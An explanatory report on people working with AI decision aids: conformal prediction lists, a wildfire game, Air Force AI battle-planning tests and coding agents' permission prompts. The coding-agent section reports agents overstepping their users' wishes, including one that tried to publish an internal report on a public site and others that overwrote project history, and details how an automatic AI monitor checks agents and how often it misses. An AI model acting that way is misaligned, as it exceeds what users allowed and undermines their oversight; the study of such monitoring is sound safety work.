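A person may have been able to help because the system left the choice to them only where the AI scored the actions almost equally. The AI's ranking is probably least reliable there, and a poor choice does little harm if the scores are roughly right. Players could not make the large mistakes they made when playing alone. In the drone experiment, by contrast, every wrong action on the list led to a crash, which may be why a shorter list did not help until only one action was left.

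Straitouri and colleagues say that their method ensures an average result at least as good as that of the person or the AI alone, because the search can choose to let the person play alone (ε = 1) or to leave everything to the AI (ε = 0). This holds only if the search has enough games to recognise the best setting and if later games resemble the earlier ones. A game with fixed rules easily meets the second condition, but real fires might not, for example if a drought changed how fast they spread.

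The researchers list other limits. They tested only one task, which they call a toy game. The method needs a set of separate actions, so it could not directly help a doctor choose a dose from a continuous range. They optimised only the average result, whereas a fire service would also have to consider safety and fairness.

### Short lists with a chosen error rate

The wildfire system builds on earlier work on single judgements, such as naming the disease in a scan. For such judgements, researchers often use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's estimates into a list of possible answers. The designer chooses how often the list may leave out the right answer, and the method calculates how long each list has to be.

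The designer first needs a set of calibration cases with known answers. For each one, the designer calculates a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. If there are *n* cases and the designer will accept an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

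Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The list for each new case then includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 10% of asthma, the doctor sees pneumonia and bronchitis. If it gives pneumonia 95%, the doctor sees only pneumonia.

The method comes with a *coverage guarantee*:

probability that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α.

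The reason is that, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are put in order. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer is on the list. This is true even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee has two limits. It no longer holds if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance because a hospital has bought a different scanner. It is also an average over all cases. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and their lists are right 99% of the time, the lists for the other 20%, the patients for whom a doctor most needs help, could be right only 54% of the time and the average would still be 90%.

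### Whether the lists help people

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested these lists in a randomised trial. The main part had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

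For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. They told participants how often that was and let them choose answers not on the list.

| Task | Model's first choice was right | Conformal list included the right answer | Average length of conformal list | People with the list beat the model alone |
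|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | Yes |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | No |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | No |

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with no help or with three answers every time. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three answers. The benefit was greatest when the list contained a single answer. In a further test, the researchers made the emotion lists slightly longer, averaging 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The lists did not consistently make people faster.

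Complementarity is harder to achieve than helping people, because people with help must also do better than the model alone. The lists met this standard only for the photographs, where people were better than the model even without help. For emotions and names, always taking the model's first choice would have produced better results than the average person achieved with a list.

In the emotion task, people choosing from a list did worse than the model because they too often missed the right answer when the list included it. The list included it 91.8% of the time, so people had to pick it in at least 73% of those cases to match the model's 67.2% accuracy. They were right only 59.1% of the time overall, so they can have picked it in at most 64% of those cases.

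Participants chose from the conformal lists about as often as the lists contained the right answer. For emotions, both figures were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length helps people recognise when they can trust a list. The matching totals do not prove this, because people may have chosen outside the list when it contained the right answer and from the list when it did not. People also tended to do worse with the lists than without them on some objects that the model was bad at recognising, including batteries and buckets.

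Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that a coverage guarantee is what a decision maker needs. They argue that it is unclear how the guarantee relates to people's goals or to the ways they use a list. Suppose the list of possible diagnoses for a skin lesion includes a harmless mole and melanoma. The doctor can't tell from the list whether the chance of melanoma is 15% or 50%, and the error rate counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a missed mole.

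With accurate probabilities, the doctor could weigh the chance of each disease against the harm of missing it. But modern neural networks often give probabilities that are too high or too low, which is one reason researchers turned to conformal prediction. A designer could test whether doctors decide better with the list, with probabilities corrected against past cases, or with both.

### Strict and lenient lists

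Cresswell and colleagues used *lenient* lists, which people could ignore. With a *strict* list, the person must choose one of the answers shown. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed strict lists in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* so that experts would not have to judge when to trust the computer. But if the right answer is missing from the list, the expert cannot give it, even if they are certain of it.

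The designer can make this rarer by choosing a lower error rate, but the lists then become longer and the choice harder. The 2022 paper therefore includes a way to search for the error rate at which experts are most accurate. The paper tested strict lists only in simulations. In 2024, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez followed it with a study comparing people who had to choose from the list with people who did not. The wildfire paper cites both works as examples of complementarity in single judgements.

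A little arithmetic shows when strictness is worth its price. Let α again be the share of lists that leave out the right answer. Suppose that, when the right answer is on the list, people given a lenient list miss it more often than people given a strict one, by an amount *d*, because they sometimes choose something off the list. When the right answer is missing, suppose they supply it themselves in a share *c* of cases. A strict list then gives more right answers if

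(1 − α)*d* > α*c*.

The case for making people keep to the list gets stronger as the list's error rate falls. With an error rate of 10%, the strict list is better unless *c* is more than nine times *d*. If people with lenient lists lose 3% of the right answers that are on the list, they would have to recover more than 27% of the missing ones to make up for it. With an error rate of 2%, *c* would have to be more than 49 times *d*, which is impossible if *d* is 3%.

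The case against the lenient list is weaker if the missing answers are the important ones. A model is likely to leave out a rare disease because it was trained on few examples of it. If failing to recover a missing answer does ten times as much harm as losing a listed one, a doctor using the 10% lists with a *d* of 3% would need to recover only 2.7% of the missing answers for the lenient list to be better.

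The drone experiment could not show this drawback, because the AI never removed the right action in the scored flights. In the wildfire game, the system must sometimes have removed the best square, but the player could often choose another that was nearly as good. If a system removes the correct diagnosis, there may be no alternative that is nearly as good.

Strict lists also make errors in the list harder to discover. Hospital records would show which listed disease the doctor chose, but not that the doctor wanted to choose another. A designer could add a "none of these" button that sends the case to a colleague. This would still mostly limit doctors to the list, and it would create a record of cases where the list may have been wrong. A way to reject the list may also be legally necessary, since the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can disregard the output.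 Being able to reject the list matters even more when a computer narrows down thousands of machine-made options, as it might with AI-generated battle plans, because nobody could look through everything it had removed.

### Why this pair did better than most

In the wildfire game, a decision task in which the AI was much stronger than the people, the combination of the two did slightly better than the AI alone. This looks surprising beside the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI tended to do worse under these conditions than the better of the two alone.

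The two findings are compatible because an average loss over many studies can include exceptions, and a gain of 2.31% is small. The wildfire system's design also gave it advantages. Its strict list prevented players from replacing a very good action with one that the AI considered very bad. The researchers also tried many degrees of freedom and could pick the one that worked best, whereas an experiment with one fixed design gives researchers no chance to correct a poor choice. When players could select any burning square, they did much worse than the AI. The combination's success therefore depended heavily on ε, even though the AI stayed the same.

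Cresswell and colleagues' results fit the meta-analysis more closely. Their participants beat the model only in the photograph task, where people already did better than the model on their own. The drone experiment cannot add to the evidence on complementarity, because its AI was always right and left no room for people to improve on it.

A better AI would also change the best setting. If the network in the wildfire game made fewer mistakes, players would have less to correct, and the search would probably settle on a smaller ε and shorter lists. A designer who repeated the search after every improvement might eventually leave the operator with one option at nearly every turn. In the drone experiment, people felt less responsible for what happened when they were given only one option.

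## The US Air Force's tests of AI-generated battle plans

The US Air Force has tested software that offers people far more options than they could produce themselves, unlike the drone and wildfire systems, which helped people by removing options. Its users are *air battle managers*, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. In 2025 the Air Force ran three two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers wrote software that proposed actions, and battle managers chose among them.

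The experiments follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH round in 2025 dealt with one decision. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a baseline. The programmers then wrote software for the same decision and tested it with the battle managers in further simulations. A later experiment, MASH, combined the three decisions.

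| Experiment | What the software helped decide | Who wrote it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against a target or other object | Four companies and an Air Force team | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapons to use against a target | Six companies and an Air Force team | US battle managers |
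| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to combine weapons, aircraft and support into a plan | Six companies and an Air Force team | US, Canadian and British operators |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three, in sequence | Six companies and an Air Force team | US Air Force and Space Force operators |

### Thousands of options in an hour

In DASH 1, teams made decisions seven times as fast with the software as without it. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), also reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often. Some of the speedup may have come from practice, because everyone worked without the software first and the second set of problems was similar.

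The software in DASH 2 gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons for the ranking, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force again rated the software about as accurate as people.

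In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two thirds of that program's invalid recommendations had the same cause. Programmers can quickly correct such a fault once someone finds it, but until then it can make many of the options on a list invalid.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said in September 2025 that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). For example, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor may not find the target.

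The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported the same remarks. The software in Claude's example had left something out, while "hallucination" usually means something that an AI has made up. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the commander of the squadron that hosts the experiments said that some bad recommendations arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. An operator may find an omission harder to catch than an invented fact, because nothing on the screen is false.

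The published figures for DASH 2 are also hard to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain in speed, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, put the gain at sixteen-fold. A team that writes three plans in 16 minutes would write about 11 in an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that number, not 30 times as published. The Air Force may have averaged the results of several programs or counted solutions in different ways.

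### When the software's plans were better

The software in DASH 3 had to produce fuller plans. A plan for a bomber, for instance, might include its route, refuelling, intelligence aircraft and attacks on enemy air defences. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software could produce plans in less than a minute, and the organisers saw no hallucinations. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

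Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, including some about ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people often forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best program had reworked all the data so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

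The comparison is also between the best of several programs and the human plans as a whole. The best human team may have done much better than 48%, and the other programs much worse than 97%. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the software could now avoid the kind of mistake Claude had described.

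Some battle managers treated the software's plans as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of them "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Like the doctors who changed parts of the AI's sepsis treatments, an operator who edits a plan can correct a weakness but also break a combination that worked.

### Putting the three steps together

In MASH, one program listed the possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third built plans around the highest-ranked matches. Different companies could supply the programs. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six with the software. The team had also practiced for a week by then.

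An error at an early step can carry through to the final plans. If each of three programs gave a sound result 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three results would be sound only about 73% of the time. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

The Air Force has not released accuracy figures for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. In a further DASH round, which the Air Force described in September 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says that software measured the crew's work in real time, but gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

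### What the Air Force has not published

The Air Force has not said how many battle managers took part in the three DASH experiments of 2025, or how many plans it used to calculate the percentages. The fewer the plans, the less certain the percentages are. If 12 of 25 human plans were viable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%, compared with about 42% to 54% if 120 of 250 were viable.

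The Air Force has also not said who judged whether a plan was viable, what standard they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The host squadron analyses the results, and an Air Force research unit collected data on the operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. A plan can be viable without being good, so the percentages do not show whether the software found better plans or only more plans that met a minimum standard.

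The most important missing result is whether battle managers spotted the bad plans. The 97% and 48% figures are for plans that software and people produced separately. To show whether battle managers improved on the software, the Air Force would have to report how often their final choices were viable.

According to the first section's formula, when 70% of the software's recommendations are valid, operators improve the result if they correct bad recommendations at more than about 2.3 times the rate at which they spoil good ones. When 97% are valid, that multiple has to be more than 32.

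Some evidence suggests that military training reduces automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to the bias. But they identified each target themselves before seeing any advice, which makes it easier to resist mistaken advice. They also judged one identification at a time, whereas a battle manager may have hundreds of plans to consider. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries use AI advice as limited.

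### Fifty minutes to check one problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Suppose an operator can check a plan in ten seconds. Checking all 300 options for one problem would take 50 minutes. Checking all 6,000 would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, so 17 people would have to do nothing else for an hour to keep up with one program.

With 20 problems to solve in an hour, a single operator has three minutes for each. At ten seconds per plan, that is enough time to check 18 of the 300 plans, or 6%. Ten seconds may be too short for a plan like those in DASH 3, which involve several aircraft, refuelling and timing.

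Nobody has to read the whole list to find a plan that works, however. The operator could start at the top and take the first one that looks sound. Let *v* be the share of plans that are viable and *m* the share of faulty plans that the operator fails to recognise. If the operator never rejects a viable plan, and faults are scattered at random through the list, the chance of choosing a faulty plan is

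(1 − *v*)*m* / [*v* + (1 − *v*)*m*].

If 70% of plans are viable, an operator who misses half of the faulty ones will choose a faulty plan about 18% of the time. An operator who misses a tenth of them will do so about 4% of the time. In both cases the operator will usually accept one of the first two plans, after ten or twenty seconds. If 97% of plans are viable, even the operator who misses half of the faulty ones will choose a faulty plan only about 1.5% of the time.

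The long list therefore does little harm if the operator needs only a workable plan and can recognise one. The calculation is too optimistic if several plans share the same fault. A program that ignores the weather might put infrared-guided weapons in all of its first ten plans, and an operator who misses the problem in the first will probably miss it in the rest. Finding the best plan would still mean comparing all 300 or relying on the software's ranking.

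Armies also want this kind of software because it needs fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They warn that staff may spend less time cross-checking information because they assume the system has already done it. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces using such systems reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war.

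### The choices hidden in a ranking

An operator who has time to review only 18 plans depends on the software to put the right 18 first. The order reflects judgements about what matters. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes similar software that would compare plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommend the best, so someone has to decide how much each of these counts.

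Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of destroying the target and a 5% chance of losing an aircraft. Plan B has an 80% chance of destroying it and a 1% chance of losing an aircraft. A simple program could score each plan as

score = probability of success − *w* × probability of losing an aircraft,

where *w* is how bad it is to lose an aircraft compared with failing to destroy the target. Plan A ranks higher if *w* is less than 2.5, and plan B if it is more. With 300 plans on the list, a change in *w* could move a plan out of the first 18, where the operator would never see it. Whoever sets *w* has made part of the decision, perhaps months before the battle.

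The Air Force says the software ranks options according to the commander's intent, a statement of what the commander wants to achieve. This should leave the priorities with the commander, but a program has to turn that statement into something it can calculate. Before DASH 3, the company with the best program had "translated all the narratives" in the briefing, which included the commander's intent, so its programmers may have had to interpret what the commander meant. A commander could check their interpretation by changing a priority and seeing whether the ranking changes as expected.

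Ohlund says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that with a human "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes the final decisions. This is still decision-stage control because a person selects the action, but the computer determines which options get attention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that ranks plans for commanders.

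*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a more extreme version of the problem, in which software filters out the alternatives and the commander sees a single target to approve. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the alternatives are still visible. In principle, someone given a list of 300 plans can see them all, but in practice a person with three minutes won't get to the 250th.

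Talbert describes a training exercise in which software monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a person who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's images below more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst found the person only after another sensor suggested that they had left, which prompted the analyst to review the recording.

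To protect the commander's choice, Talbert would require software to show competing options or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer. The software would also have to hide its confidence scores until the operator had made a first judgement. Before a strike, the person authorising it would have to explain in one sentence why the target met the criteria. Talbert accepts that such steps may be impractical in missile defence.

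### Why a commander might want the longer list

The Air Force argues that more options would help because people under pressure consider too few. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the 52-decision model, says a rich set of options can offset human biases. In DASH 2, a sergeant said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Ohlund adds that a commander with several plans ready can switch to another as the battle develops.

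A list also reduces the harm done by rejecting a good plan. Suppose an operator wrongly rejects 5% of viable plans. If the operator must then write a replacement, and only 48% of human plans are viable, the operator ends up with an unworkable plan in 2.6% of the cases where the first plan was viable. If the operator instead takes another plan from a program that is right 97% of the time, that figure falls to 0.15%. Even a second or third option from the software would bring most of this benefit, as long as it did not share the first one's faults.

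Both arguments depend on how different the options are. Five plans that use different weapons and routes may give a commander much more choice than three hundred that vary only in timing or altitude. The Air Force has not said how varied the 6,000 solutions were. Software could group similar plans and show the best of each group. However, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which describes a planning system for ground combat, lists the best way to group results as an unsolved problem.

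The most valuable additions may also be the hardest to check. The sergeant who had not thought of satellites said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He might welcome a plan that used a satellite but miss a fault that a Space Force officer would see at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, would at first limit AI to narrow tasks in which people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. That would make errors easier to catch but would also rule out many of the unfamiliar options the Air Force hopes to gain. Putting a Space Force officer in the crew, as the later experiments did, keeps more of those options and adds someone who can judge them.

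## Coding agents that ask before they act

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and change files and run commands on a computer. A programmer who works with one may face hundreds of decisions in a day, most of them trivial, whereas a battle manager in the Air Force experiments had about 20 problems to solve in an hour. If someone asks the agent to repair a website, it might search the code, edit four files, install a missing component and run some tests. Most of these steps are harmless, but one wrong command can erase a database or publish a password.

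### A command, a plan or a question

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can put a decision to its user in three forms.

Coding agents most commonly ask by prompting the user to approve one command. In Manual mode, Anthropic's agent stops before most commands, file edits and internet connections. The user sees the command and can approve it, change it, or reject it and explain why, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. With one click, the user can also stop the agent from asking about similar commands, which removes all of them from decision-stage control.

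In *plan mode*, the agent studies the code and writes a plan of the changes it would make, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning. The user can also rewrite the plan first. This is level 5 again, but one approval covers many actions. A user who then lets the agent work alone has approved the main steps without seeing every command the agent will run.

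The agent can also ask multiple-choice questions, such as which database to use for a new project. It can ask up to four at a time, each with two to four answers, and an application can let users type their own answer. This resembles level 3 of the ten-level scale, where the person chooses from a short list and then carries out the action. Here the person chooses but the agent carries out the action, a combination the scale doesn't include.

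### What a high approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although Anthropic has not said whether it counted the same kinds of users and commands both times.

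A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected only that command would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Actual users rejected about 30 commands in a thousand, so if dangerous commands are that rare, users must have rejected nearly all of the 30 for other reasons, such as wanting a different approach. The rate can't show whether the dangerous command was among them.

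Users' settings are another hint that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Some of these users may have had good reason, such as working in an isolated copy of a project where the agent could do little damage, but for others the prompts were no longer a safeguard.

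### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by planting some, so that it would know which commands were dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Each tester saw one such command, so there were 1,053 in total.

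The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check did equally well throughout. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. But the drop would also fit with people learning to stop reading after repeated harmless prompts.

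The test may make people look worse than they are in real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had erased the work. They also lacked a real user's main advantage over an automatic check, which is knowing what they meant. In March, Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and would know that at once if they read the approval prompt.

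However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise. People also have little reason to look closely at a command they can approve with a single click. A programmer who typed the command would have another chance to notice a mistake, like a pilot who enters a clearance by hand.

Even a weak check can be worthwhile if the errors are bad enough. But if one command in a thousand is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, they review about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command they catch, which takes about ten hours at five seconds a prompt.

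### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject only about 3% of the single commands it proposes, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents.

This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. A plan has more parts, and any of them may be a reason to reject it. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and rejects a plan whenever one of its steps seems wrong. If the plan has 16 steps, the user will reject

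1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans, without being any more critical than before. Rejecting a plan is also milder than rejecting a command, because "keep planning" is the ordinary way to ask for a change.

Judging one plan is less repetitive than judging 50 commands, so the user is more likely to stay attentive. A plan also concerns things the user knows about, such as what the website is for and which parts of it must not change, while a command may use a tool the user has never heard of. The user can also object to a plan before the agent has done any work.

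Reviewing an agent's plan can't replace checking its commands, because some dangers arise only during the work. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned this step, but an automatic check blocked it.

### Automatic checking becomes the default

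When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. It has since made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can switch back to Manual mode or write rules that still require Claude Code to ask before running particular commands.

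The automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first step leans towards blocking, and a slower second step re-examines the actions that the first one flagged. The first step alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real overreaching ones. Adding the second step reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. A wrongly blocked action does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

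With auto mode on, the agent runs most commands without asking the user, who can see afterwards what it did. This is closer to level 7 than to level 5 and is no longer decision-stage control. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, because it sells the work its agents do and an agent that doesn't wait for its user can do more. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code), although those teams may have been more productive anyway. This doesn't make the 13.6% figure wrong, but it is a reason to want a similar test by someone who doesn't sell coding agents.

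Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

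Anthropic compared people with the automatic check but reported no test of the two working together. Its figures show that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people rejected six that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table come from these counts.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
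| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. People caught about 5% of the commands the check missed and about 15% of those it blocked, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

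If the person could instead overrule the check, the result could be far worse. If people answered as they did in the test, they would let through 800 of the 937 commands the check had blocked. Real users might read the prompts more carefully, because they would see far fewer of them and each would carry a warning. They might also trust the check so much that they stopped looking for what it had missed. Only a test of the person and the check together could show which effect is stronger.

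Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the later test suggests that few people do.

### The case for better questions

One response to approval fatigue is to let software approve the commands. Another is to redesign the agent and the job so that people can judge well, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agents wear down the attention and skill needed to supervise them, much as Bainbridge said automation did in industrial plants. They also point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can do it at every decision.

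Coding agents add a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because a model's developers may use people's approvals to train its next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth explanations and plans that are easy to skim, which makes later mistakes harder to catch.

Some of their remedies change how the user makes each decision. The user might record a view before seeing the agent's proposal, or choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single action. The agent could finish a group of related changes and present them together. Software could check whatever needs no judgement, so the user can concentrate on the rest. Employers could provide other remedies, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing by approving.

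Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic used a planted error only to measure people, but planted errors might also train them. In Manzey's space-capsule experiment, students who had seen the computer fail once were less likely to accept its later mistake. Mitchell and colleagues admit that an employer could misuse records of missed errors to judge staff.

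They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise. This shows that the user's task is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Anthropic's figures give little sign of learning so far, though, since approval rates rose between March and August.

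Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem. These would help, they say, but no screen design can make up for a session that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, so even a clear plan can give false reassurance.

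The automatic check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks to support human review, but they cite no experiment in which a better prompt brings people anywhere near that level. For catching dangerous commands, the evidence favours relying mainly on the automatic check.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action when an agent takes a long series of steps. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Fewer prompts should help people stay alert, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Users also need questions they are well placed to answer.

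### Showing the choices nobody asked about

Many of an agent's choices are harmless enough to pass a safety check but may still be wrong for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the correct price for state residents. The teacher checks it against the aquarium's website and buys the tickets, but some of the children live out of state and have to pay more. The teacher knew where the children lived but did not know that residency affected the price.

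Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether people make better use of an agent's answer if they can see the approaches it did not take. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. One of the study's two questions was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts had worked out several defensible ways to analyse the data, with results ranging from a positive effect to a negative one.

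Each participant made an estimate, looked at the AI's analysis, and then estimated again. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was the highest or lowest. For the other question, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, along with the choices that made them differ.

People deferred less to the extreme result when they could see the alternatives. The weight of advice, the measure used in the pathology experiment, fell by 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. Participants also tended to finish closer to the middle of the range of results.

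People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with alternatives and rated the task about 0.7 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. Showing nine analyses instead of three made no clear further difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule one out.

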